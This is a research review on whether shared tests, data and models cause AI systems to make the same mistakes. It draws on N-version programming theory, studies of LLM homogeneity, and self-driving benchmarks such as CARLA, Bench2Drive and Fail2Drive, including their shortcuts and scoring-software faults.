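
*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures instead of one. It followed five families of open models, including Gemma and Qwen, using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. By the usual embedding measure, different families' answers grew 10% closer, which agrees with Patel's result. But when the researchers matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance grew by 9.6%. Models also diverged in vocabulary and in how they began and ended an answer. The distance between families changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

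The sentence-level measure seems more trustworthy. When eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, their judgments of meaning correlated at 0.61 with sentence matching but only 0.42 with ordinary embeddings. An embedding of a whole answer mainly reflects its topic, so two models can make different points about the same topic and still score as near-copies. But the count of 14 out of 21 depends on which measures the researchers chose, and many of them concern style or layout, such as ending with an offer of further help, which has little to do with whether two models share a misconception. Qiu and colleagues also used mostly small models, because they needed at least 30 answers to every prompt, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

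### What sets models apart

Companies' models have recognizable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five models from 2024 had written a text: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. The program was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers then altered the texts and retrained the program to find out what it relied on.

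| What the program received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 97.1% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Much of the difference lies in word choice and layout. For example, GPT-4o often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to use phrases such as "according to the text". But the program still did far better than chance on summaries, which remove most of the original wording, so the models must also differ somewhat in what they include.

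The classifier result is good evidence that the models aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't contradict the exam results. The classifier needs only a few consistent differences to tell two models apart, whereas Kim's team measured how often they give the same wrong answer. Two models can therefore be easy to tell apart and still share many wrong answers.

Differences over values matter more for behavior. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing values, and the responses of twelve leading models. Model families consistently ranked the values differently, even though their developers had similar training objectives. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave, were 5 to 13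 times as common.

The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the results can't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. They suggest that models with similar training can still behave differently when their instructions are vague or contradictory. The disagreement also helped the researchers find gaps in the specifications. If all twelve models had resolved a conflict in the same way, the researchers would have had no such warning, even if every model had broken the rules.

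## Are shared tests the cause of shared mistakes?

Shared tests probably cause some shared mistakes, but correlations between systems' errors on benchmarks can't show how many. Separately built systems would make some of the same mistakes even without a common test, because some problems are hard for almost all of them. Language models also learn from overlapping text, use similar designs, and sometimes train on each other's answers.

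Each possible cause should produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Where shared mistakes should be most common |
|---|---|
| Hard inputs | On the same inputs for all systems, even those with nothing else in common |
| Shared training data | On subjects that the common sources get wrong or leave out |
| Similar architecture | Between systems of the same design, even if they learned from different data |
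| Training on another model's outputs | Between a model and the one it learned from, including odd mistakes that other models don't make |
| Shared tests | On the kinds of task that a popular test rewards wrongly or omits, and mainly after developers adopt the test |

These patterns overlap. A subject that the web covers badly may also be difficult, and test writers may have left it out for the same reason. Causes can also combine. A mistake that came from the training data may persist in every developer's model because a shared test doesn't check for it.

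### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models existed. They hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. The method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually won't, even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

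P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, (E[θ])², is the rate we would expect if programs failed independently. The variance adds to that rate unless every input is equally likely to make a program fail.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a 1% chance of defeating a program, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. A single program then fails 5.9% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.35% of the time (0.059²). They actually do so 2.5% of the time:

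0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

When one program fails, the other has a 43% chance of failing too, because the first failure is a sign that the input was hard. Adding a third program and taking a majority vote lowers the failure rate only from 5.9% to 5.0%. If the programs failed independently, the rate would fall to 1.0%.

In this model, how "hard" an input is (θ) depends on who writes the programs as well as on the input itself. If every programming course skipped a topic, for example, θ would be high for inputs involving that topic. Shared data, designs and tests could each raise θ on particular inputs, so a correlation that fits the formula doesn't rule out any of them.

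Teams that work in deliberately different ways may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, if the hard 10% for method A were all easy for method B, and vice versa, both programs would fail together on only 0.11% of inputs, less often than if their failures were independent. In practice, most methods probably struggle with some of the same inputs. Laboratories that train similar neural networks on much of the same web text are probably closer to using one method than two.

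### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted 28th version.

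Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. The researchers had given everyone the same rounding function for comparisons, so a shared component contributed to this fault. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. The common faults that the researchers first examined all affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't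 explain them.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is good evidence that failures can be correlated without much shared testing. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the experiment, and Knight and Leveson deliberately used a different set for each. But they gave every student the same 15 worked examples for debugging, so the programs did share some tests.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the assignment was small, the process was casual and 200 test cases were too few. In their own study of six programs, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance.

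In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated, as many of their own programs had. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether its programs failed independently, and noted that the group's 64-page specification had dictated many of the algorithms. A NASA study of 20 programs, which involved one of the critics, had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others.

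Their reply also casts doubt on whether more testing would have helped. In a separate experiment with eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing tended to miss the faults behind correlated failures, possibly because people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. The UCLA figures fit this explanation, though the numbers are tiny. One identical pair was among the 82 faults found before acceptance, and another was among the 11 found afterwards. Testing may remove individual faults more easily than shared ones. If so, it could raise the proportion of shared faults without creating any new ones.

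Later work supported the main result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programs were developed would have done little to prevent the faults behind correlated failures. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a review of safety methods for self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) call the lack of independence a robust finding that several groups have replicated. They add that using different versions still reduces the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred on average.

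### What a shared test adds

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, worked out mathematically what happens when two programs go through the same tests. They assumed that programmers perfectly repair every failure the tests reveal. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random program still fails on input x after testing with suite t, and let ζ(x) be the average of this over all the suites that testers might have drawn. If the two programs get separately drawn suites, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share a suite, the probability is

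P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

where T is the suite that testers happen to draw. The more the choice of suite affects which faults survive, the larger the variance is.

In the earlier example, two self-driving cars may fail to see a mattress in the lane at night. Suppose 40% of newly designed cars have this fault, half of all possible test suites include a mattress, and every developer who tests with a mattress fixes the fault.

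| How the developers test | A given car has the fault | Both cars have it |
|---|---|---|
| Each draws its own suite | 20% | 4% |
| Both use the same suite | 20% | 8% |
| Both use both suites | 10% | 4% |

Sharing one suite doubles the chance that both cars have the fault, though each car is as reliable as before. If the developers instead pool their suites, each car becomes more reliable and a joint failure is no more likely than with separate testing. Popov and Littlewood note that pooling may be the best choice when tests are expensive to write but cheap to run.

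The result doesn't apply directly to AI. In the model, tests can only remove faults, but AI developers also train and select for high scores, so a bad test can spread a fault such as flattery. Popov and Littlewood suggest that a wrong instruction sent to every team could be treated as a common test that creates failures instead of removing them, but they leave the details for later work. A benchmark with errors in its answer key might have a similar effect on developers who train for it.

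Their formula also shows why the influence of a shared test is hard to detect. It averages over all the suites that testers might have drawn, but developers have already settled on particular ones. Suppose the suite they share contains no mattress. Then 40% of cars have the fault, and two separately built cars both have it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). An observer would see the same numbers if every suite had included a mattress but 40% of developers had been unable to fix the fault. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would have to compare these cars with cars developed under a different suite.

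### Shared data and shared models

Researchers can vary some of the other causes directly. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems built from common parts will fail the same people more often. They measured this as

observed rate at which every system fails a person / rate expected if failures were independent

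A value of 1 means that systems fail the same person only as often as chance would predict. If two cars each miss 10% of obstacles, and both miss the same 5%, they would score 5 on the equivalent measure for obstacles.

To study shared data, the researchers trained small models on records of German loans and US census responses. The models predicted different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained all the models on the same people's records in one version of the experiment, and trained each model on different people from the same dataset in the other.

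Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models that were not, even though the two groups had nearly identical individual error rates. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew, since large samples from one population are much alike. This is the clearest evidence that a shared component can cause shared failures, because the researchers controlled which models shared it. But the experiments used simple models and tabular data, which are very different from a language model and its training text.

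The results for shared models were mixed. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues adapted one called CLIP to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace, and compared the results with models of the same design trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch failed on the same photographs more often than those built on CLIP did, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity dataset because they were trained only on it, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

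How developers adapted a foundation model also mattered. Probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top of it, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. Probing led to more shared failures for both images and text. A third method, which the researchers tried only on text, left 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged, yet it produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning. The proportion of a model that two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together. (The text results compare failure rates for men and women, because the datasets had no individuals in common.)

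None of these experiments varied the tests that developers used. They do show that two systems can share failures because of their data or how they were adapted, and that the number of shared failures can differ a lot between systems with similar accuracy.

### Convergence between models with different tests

Models may also become alike because they are all learning about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) studied representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses internally to encode its inputs. They found that as image models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model increasingly represent the same things as similar. For example, an image model might give photographs of a dog and a wolf similar representations, and a language model might do the same with their captions. Huh and colleagues propose that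 models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality.

Image models and language models have few benchmarks in common, so shared tests are unlikely to explain their convergence. But some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons why larger models look more alike than they are. First, larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some common measures find similarity between long lists even when the representations are unrelated. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so larger models have far more chances of a lucky match.

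To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for instance, captions no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, measures that compare the overall pattern of distances no longer showed much convergence. But the overlap between models in each item's nearest neighbors still increased with model size.

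*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It found each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the shortest total length, and counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on these links also tended to rise with model capacity, even after the correction for chance, but agreement on the distances themselves was much weaker.

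The critics therefore dispute what is converging and how far, but they still find some convergence. The link between that convergence and shared mistakes is less certain. Two models that both represent dogs as similar to wolves may confuse the same animals, but they could also draw the line between dogs and wolves in different places and so make different mistakes.

Convergence may also occur in world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next in an environment, such as how objects will move. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that world models learning the same environment converge, though their architecture limits how far. If developers train and test their systems in the same simulator, the systems could become similar because of what they learned there, regardless of what the scoring rule rewarded.

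### Isolating the effect of a test

Kim and colleagues' regression separates the effects of company, architecture and accuracy on shared exam errors, but not the effect of tests. To estimate that effect, researchers need otherwise similar systems that were developed using different tests.

One possibility is to compare error overlap before and after a benchmark becomes popular. Overlap may rise anyway as models improve or their data grows more alike, so the comparison also needs a set of tasks that developers don't try to optimize:

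effect of the test = change in overlap on tasks like the benchmark − change in overlap on the comparison tasks

Suppose the rate at which pairs of models choose the same wrong answer rises from 40% to 55% on tasks like the benchmark, and from 40% to 50% on the comparison tasks. The estimated effect of the test would be 5 percentage points. This assumes that, without the test, the rate would have risen equally on both sets of tasks, which is hard to guarantee. Models improve fastest on popular tests, and more accurate models tend to share more wrong answers, so researchers would also have to compare models at similar levels of accuracy.

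Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues came close to this design when they compared older and newer models on two question formats, but they measured accuracy, not whether the models made the same mistakes. Researchers could extend the study by checking how often the models chose the same wrong answers in each format.

Tasks that no developer optimizes for can help show whether shared tests cause shared mistakes, even without a before-and-after comparison. If models share as many mistakes on an obscure task as on a popular one of similar difficulty, the popular test probably isn't the main reason. But tasks unaffected by optimization are hard to find, because training a model for one test may also change how it answers others.

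Researchers could also add a measure of shared tests to a regression like Kim's, using Baack and colleagues' record of which benchmarks each company reported. This would test whether companies that report more of the same benchmarks also have models that make more of the same mistakes. The answer would still be uncertain, since announcements omit many internal tests and companies with similar goals probably choose similar data as well as similar benchmarks.

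An experiment would give the most reliable answer. Researchers could randomly assign data, an architecture and a benchmark to each of many small models, then choose each model's training settings based on its score on the assigned benchmark. If pairs of models that shared only a benchmark made more of the same mistakes on new tasks than pairs that shared nothing, the benchmark would be the cause. The result might not hold for the largest models, which few researchers can afford to train even once.

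Repeating the missile experiment with coding agents instead of students would be cheaper. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Researchers could give half the agents a common test suite and each of the rest its own suite of the same size, then count how often programs in each group fail together. If all the agents used the same language model, the two groups would have the same training data and architecture, so the main difference between them would be whether they shared a test suite.

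## What has a common simulator done to driving research?

A common simulator has made it easier to compare driving programs from different research groups, but it has also led many of those programs to learn behavior that works only in that simulator. Most academic groups use CARLA, a free simulator of streets, traffic and a car's sensors, for interactive tests of self-driving software. When researchers changed its familiar scenes, leading driving programs often failed, sometimes in the same way. These programs had usually been trained in CARLA too, so it is unclear whether the shared tests or the shared training scenes caused the failures.

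### Recordings and simulated roads

An open-loop test compares a program's plan with a recording of what a human driver did. If the program's plan drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next image still comes from the human's car in the middle of the lane, so small errors never add up. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as the program directs, and the next image shows the result. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off. Open-loop tests need less computing and use real camera images, but they don't reveal whether a program can recover from its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests do, but their streets look less real.

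| Environment | What the program faces | What other vehicles do | How it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Recorded drives with real camera images | Repeat the recording | Distance from the human driver's path, and collisions |
| nuPlan | Recorded traffic, supplied as a map and exact positions instead of images | React by simple rules in closed-loop runs | Collisions, progress, comfort and other measures |
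| NAVSIM | Real camera images, from which it makes a four-second plan | Repeat the recording (version 1) or react by simple rules (version 2) | Safety, progress and comfort |
| CARLA | Artificial streets with simulated cameras and laser sensors | React | Share of the route completed, reduced for each offence |
| Bench2Drive | 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of scenario | React | CARLA's driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort |

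CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route scores 100 × 0.6 = 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50. Bench2Drive's success rate is stricter because it counts only routes that a car completes without an offence.

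The first version of NAVSIM combines five measures:

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake makes the whole score 0. TTC measures whether the car keeps clear of an imminent collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

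NAVSIM's second version adds a partial substitute for closed-loop testing. Before anyone submits a program, the organizers generate artificial camera views from many positions near the human driver's path. The program plans first from the original images and then from the artificial views. The score gives the most weight to the views closest to where the first plan would have taken the car.

### Planning with the cameras off

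nuScenes was for some time the usual open-loop test for end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into a driving plan. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network that received no camera images or laser data, only information such as the car's speed and recent path. Its average distance from the human driver's path was about 20% smaller than that of systems that could see the road.

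The recent path could have revealed part of the answer, since a human had driven it. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), leaving only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". They compared this network with UniAD and VAD, two prominent systems that use cameras to detect vehicles and map the road.

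| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions | Crossings of the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Continue straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its planned path moved only slightly further from the human driver's. Halving the speed reading instead raised the average distance between the two paths from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. About 74% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where a car's current motion is a good guide to its position three seconds later.

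The usual measures also didn't count how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, so Li and colleagues added this as a third measure. UniAD had an optional final step that adjusted its path to avoid other vehicles. A developer who measured only collisions would have kept this step because it lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it also raised the rate of edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

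Separate teams had thus built systems that relied on the same shortcut, and their shared test did not reveal it. But nuScenes also supplied the training drives, so a network could have learned the shortcut from the data even if nobody had used the test. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that the problem lies in the choice of drives and measures and that quick tests speed up development. The table partly supports this, since the edge-crossing measure separates UniAD from the network without cameras and needs no simulator.

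### Following the dots in CARLA

Closed-loop testing also produced shortcuts. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) report in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that scores on CARLA's public leaderboard rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years. They found the same two biases in nearly all the leading methods, despite their quite different designs.

CARLA describes each route with target points, which are positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. Models learned to steer towards the nearest point, which brought a drifting car back to the middle of its lane. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, they cut the corner. Jaeger and colleagues recorded two systems, TCP and TransFuser, driving into the oncoming lane for this reason.

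They then trained TransFuser with either target points or simple commands such as "turn right". With target points it completed 84% of the route on average and never strayed far from it. With commands it completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. The difference in driving score, 39 against 32, was less clear because results varied a lot between training runs.

The experiment is fairly direct evidence that a feature of a shared environment can give different systems the same habit. Every team receives the points, and a system that follows them gets further along the route, so competition for a high score favors the habit. But the experiment doesn't isolate the test's effect, because the researchers also changed the directions in training.

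The other habit was slowing down when uncertain. The models had learned by imitating an expert, a program with perfect information about the simulated world, which drove at only four speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h). TransFuser planned speeds across the whole range in between. When it was unclear whether a cyclist would pull out, the model in effect averaged "stop" and "go" and slowed down. This helped it avoid collisions. In a version that had to pick the single most likely speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Weighting the possible speeds by their probability brought the rate back down to 0.83.

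A later study, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), found driving behavior tied even more closely to CARLA's scenes. Its planner receives the exact positions of nearby objects, so faulty perception could not explain most of its errors. When the researchers moved some roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in its path, it drove straight at the sign.

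PlanT 2.0 had also learned to recognize a scenario in which a parked car pulls out. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to that scenario, so the planner began braking before the car moved. But CARLA times the parked car's move partly by the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed the move. The planner had never encountered a late start in training. Once it was within six metres, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h, into the path of the parked car.

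Gerstenecker and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which contained few kinds of obstacle and an expert that always changed lanes the same way. Their planner scored 28.6 on CARLA's official validation routes but only 13.4 when they left the test town out of its training. Familiarity with the town probably explains part of the difference, but the planner also had less variety to learn from, because the town had supplied almost 40% of the training data and the researchers replaced it by repeating other scenes.

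### A wall across the road

The same researchers built a benchmark, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), to measure how far this dependence on familiar scenes extends. It has 100 pairs of routes with 17 new kinds of scenario. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an animal crossing where CARLA would normally have a pedestrian. The researchers tested seven learned models, running each three times.

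The average success rate fell by 22.8%. This is a relative fall, so a model that succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, as the vision-language model SimLingo did, counts as losing 30.6%. For a closer look, the researchers took the four models that did well on familiar routes and combined each one's driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean:

2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

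The table shows how much this combined score changed.

| What was new | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmless, such as roadworks beside the road | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |
| Something to brake for, such as an animal | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Something to steer around, such as an unusual obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
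| A need for unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |

All four models did well when they had to brake for something unfamiliar, but badly in situations that called for unfamiliar behavior, where the average loss was 53.6%. For example, SimLingo hit pedestrians walking along the road in 87% of runs. Its verbal descriptions of its decisions often mentioned following a car or cyclist that was not there.

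The models failed most completely when a wall blocked the road. The correct response was to stop and wait a minute for it to disappear. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero, meaning none of them succeeded even once. Four of the five walls carried a full-size picture of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in one of the pictures. But the pictures can't be the whole explanation, because TransFuser++ also has a laser sensor that measures distance, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images at all.

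On other routes, the models' failures depended on different details. At roadworks, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and fell from 100 to zero without them. Two cars running different models might therefore not hit the same roadworks, even though both had learned to react to a cue rather than the blocked lane. Apart from the wall, the published averages don't show how often the models failed on the same routes.

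A rule-based planner lost only 1.7% of its combined score. It had exact information from the simulator, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its result shows that the routes could be completed, but not that hand-written rules handle surprises better.

### Errors in the scoring software

A shared benchmark can also have faults, which affect every group that uses it. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, examined the software behind Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. They found that its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, comfort and stationary time had a correlation of 0.97.

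Bench2Drive took its comfort limits from nuPlan, which records motion ten times a second and measures angles in radians. CARLA records motion 20 times a second and uses degrees, but Bench2Drive's software did not convert either. The angle mismatch alone made some turning measurements about 57 times too large, so a moving car was almost always rated uncomfortable. A stationary car passed every check, and because the software scored each second separately, a car that got stuck kept adding seconds rated as comfortable.

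Correcting the calculations lowered the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then scored comfort by distance travelled instead of time, and the correlation fell to 0.06. VAD dropped from first to fifth for comfort, and a model called Orion rose from seventh to first.

The old score could also have misled developers about what to aim for, because it made good driving seem to require a rough ride. Models with higher driving scores tended to appear less comfortable (a correlation of −0.73). With the corrected score, the researchers found no clear relationship between driving score and comfort among models that drove at similar speeds, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak one.

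A separate fault affected steering. Bench2Drive's default controller converts a model's planned path into steering commands, but it sometimes steered towards CARLA's target point instead of following that path. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of the frames. The researchers removed the override and repeated the test on ten routes. They then also corrected the target points, which the software had been placing much further ahead than in the training data.

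| Program | Default software | Without the override | With corrected target points too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed towards the target point, with no sensors | 48.57 | Not tested | Not tested |

Under the default software, UniAD and VAD had looked about equally good, and neither did much better than a car that could not see. Without the override, UniAD completed no routes successfully. The override was a fault in the default software, and it had hidden a large difference between the two models. The other six models did not use the default controller, so the override did not affect them.

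Results in CARLA also vary by chance. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports five runs of one scenario with the same settings, and the driving score was 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others. Small differences on ten routes therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain UniAD's fall of nearly 34 points, which left it with no successes.

The driving score can reward the wrong decision even when it is calculated correctly. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars so close together that nothing could pass between them safely. SimLingo drove through and hit them every time, averaging 52.2 points, while three programs that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Driving through didn't always score higher, since another model, BridgeDrive, also never stopped and averaged only 36.1. But a team choosing between SimLingo and one of the programs that stopped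 would have picked SimLingo if it relied on their scores in this scenario.

### Do the driving benchmarks agree?

If several benchmarks rank models in the same order, a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the ranking. Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight methods that developers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The two benchmarks' rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

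The older open-loop measure, distance from a human's path, predicted closed-loop driving much less well. If it were a good predictor, a smaller distance would go with a higher driving score, and the correlation would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven methods, but the figures they list give about −0.14. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

One method, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. But they also say that the version of the Bench2Drive score they used leaves out the penalty for slow driving and relaxes the time limit, so slowness can't have lowered SafeDrive's score as much as they suggest. The eight methods also differed in their sensors, network designs and training data, any of which could have affected the rankings.

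Cao and colleagues used a much larger sample, comparing NAVSIM's second version with closed-loop runs in nuPlan for 83 planners. NAVSIM's score accounted for about 80% of the variation in the nuPlan scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop alternative. However, NAVSIM takes its scenes from nuPlan's recordings, and the two scores share several measures, so some agreement was likely from the start.

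Two benchmarks can also agree because they leave out the same things, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Standard CARLA scenarios contain no wall across the road. If NAVSIM's recordings don't either, two models could rank in the same order on both benchmarks and both still drive into such a wall.

### The same test or the same teacher?

The models that failed in CARLA had shared training scenes as well as tests. Many had also been trained on demonstrations from the same rule-based driving program, PDM-Lite, which can solve all 38 scenarios in the second version of CARLA's leaderboard. PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate PDM-Lite, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes training TransFuser++ on the program's demonstrations too.

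An experiment by Bulat and colleagues suggests how an expert's mistakes could spread. They placed a vending machine partly in the lane, leaving enough room to pass. An extended version of PDM-Lite hit the machine in all 36 of its runs. So did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, two models trained on the expert's demonstrations. PlanT 2.0 passed cleanly in only 6 of 108 runs.

A common teacher doesn't fully explain the results, however. TransFuser++ had probably learned from PDM-Lite as well, but it hit the machine in only 3 of its 36 runs. It passed cleanly in 8 and didn't pass in the other 25. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20. A model can evidently avoid its teacher's mistake, perhaps because of its sensors or network design.

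The teacher can also affect which scenarios a benchmark includes. Fail2Drive uses the extended expert to check that a new scenario can be completed. That check would have classed the vending machine as an impossible obstacle, although Bulat and colleagues had measured the gap and found it wide enough. A benchmark built this way could leave out situations in which the teacher and its students make the same mistake.

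Left turns across oncoming traffic revealed a more widespread weakness. Bulat and colleagues identified 29 cases per model in which the gap between oncoming cars was too short to cross with half a second to spare, even for a car already moving. The expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in 6 and BridgeDrive in 3, while the other learned models never waited. The half-second margin is a judgment, but varying it from zero to one second did not change which models were at the top and bottom of the overall ranking. The models may have learned this failure to wait from the expert, or their training scenarios may have offered too little practice in waiting. Developers may also have had little reason to correct it if their usual tests seldom penalized it.

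Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning different benchmarks to identical models, as in the experiment suggested earlier. Half the copies of one planner could use Bench2Drive and the other half a benchmark that includes blocked roads. Training would be feasible for a small planner, since PlanT 2.0 needs only about six hours on two ordinary graphics cards. Closed-loop testing takes more computing time, and Bulat and colleagues needed roughly 220 hours on one graphics card to test seven models.

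None of this research shows whether a common simulator makes cars from different developers more compatible, because each of these benchmarks scores one car at a time, surrounded by recorded or simulated traffic.

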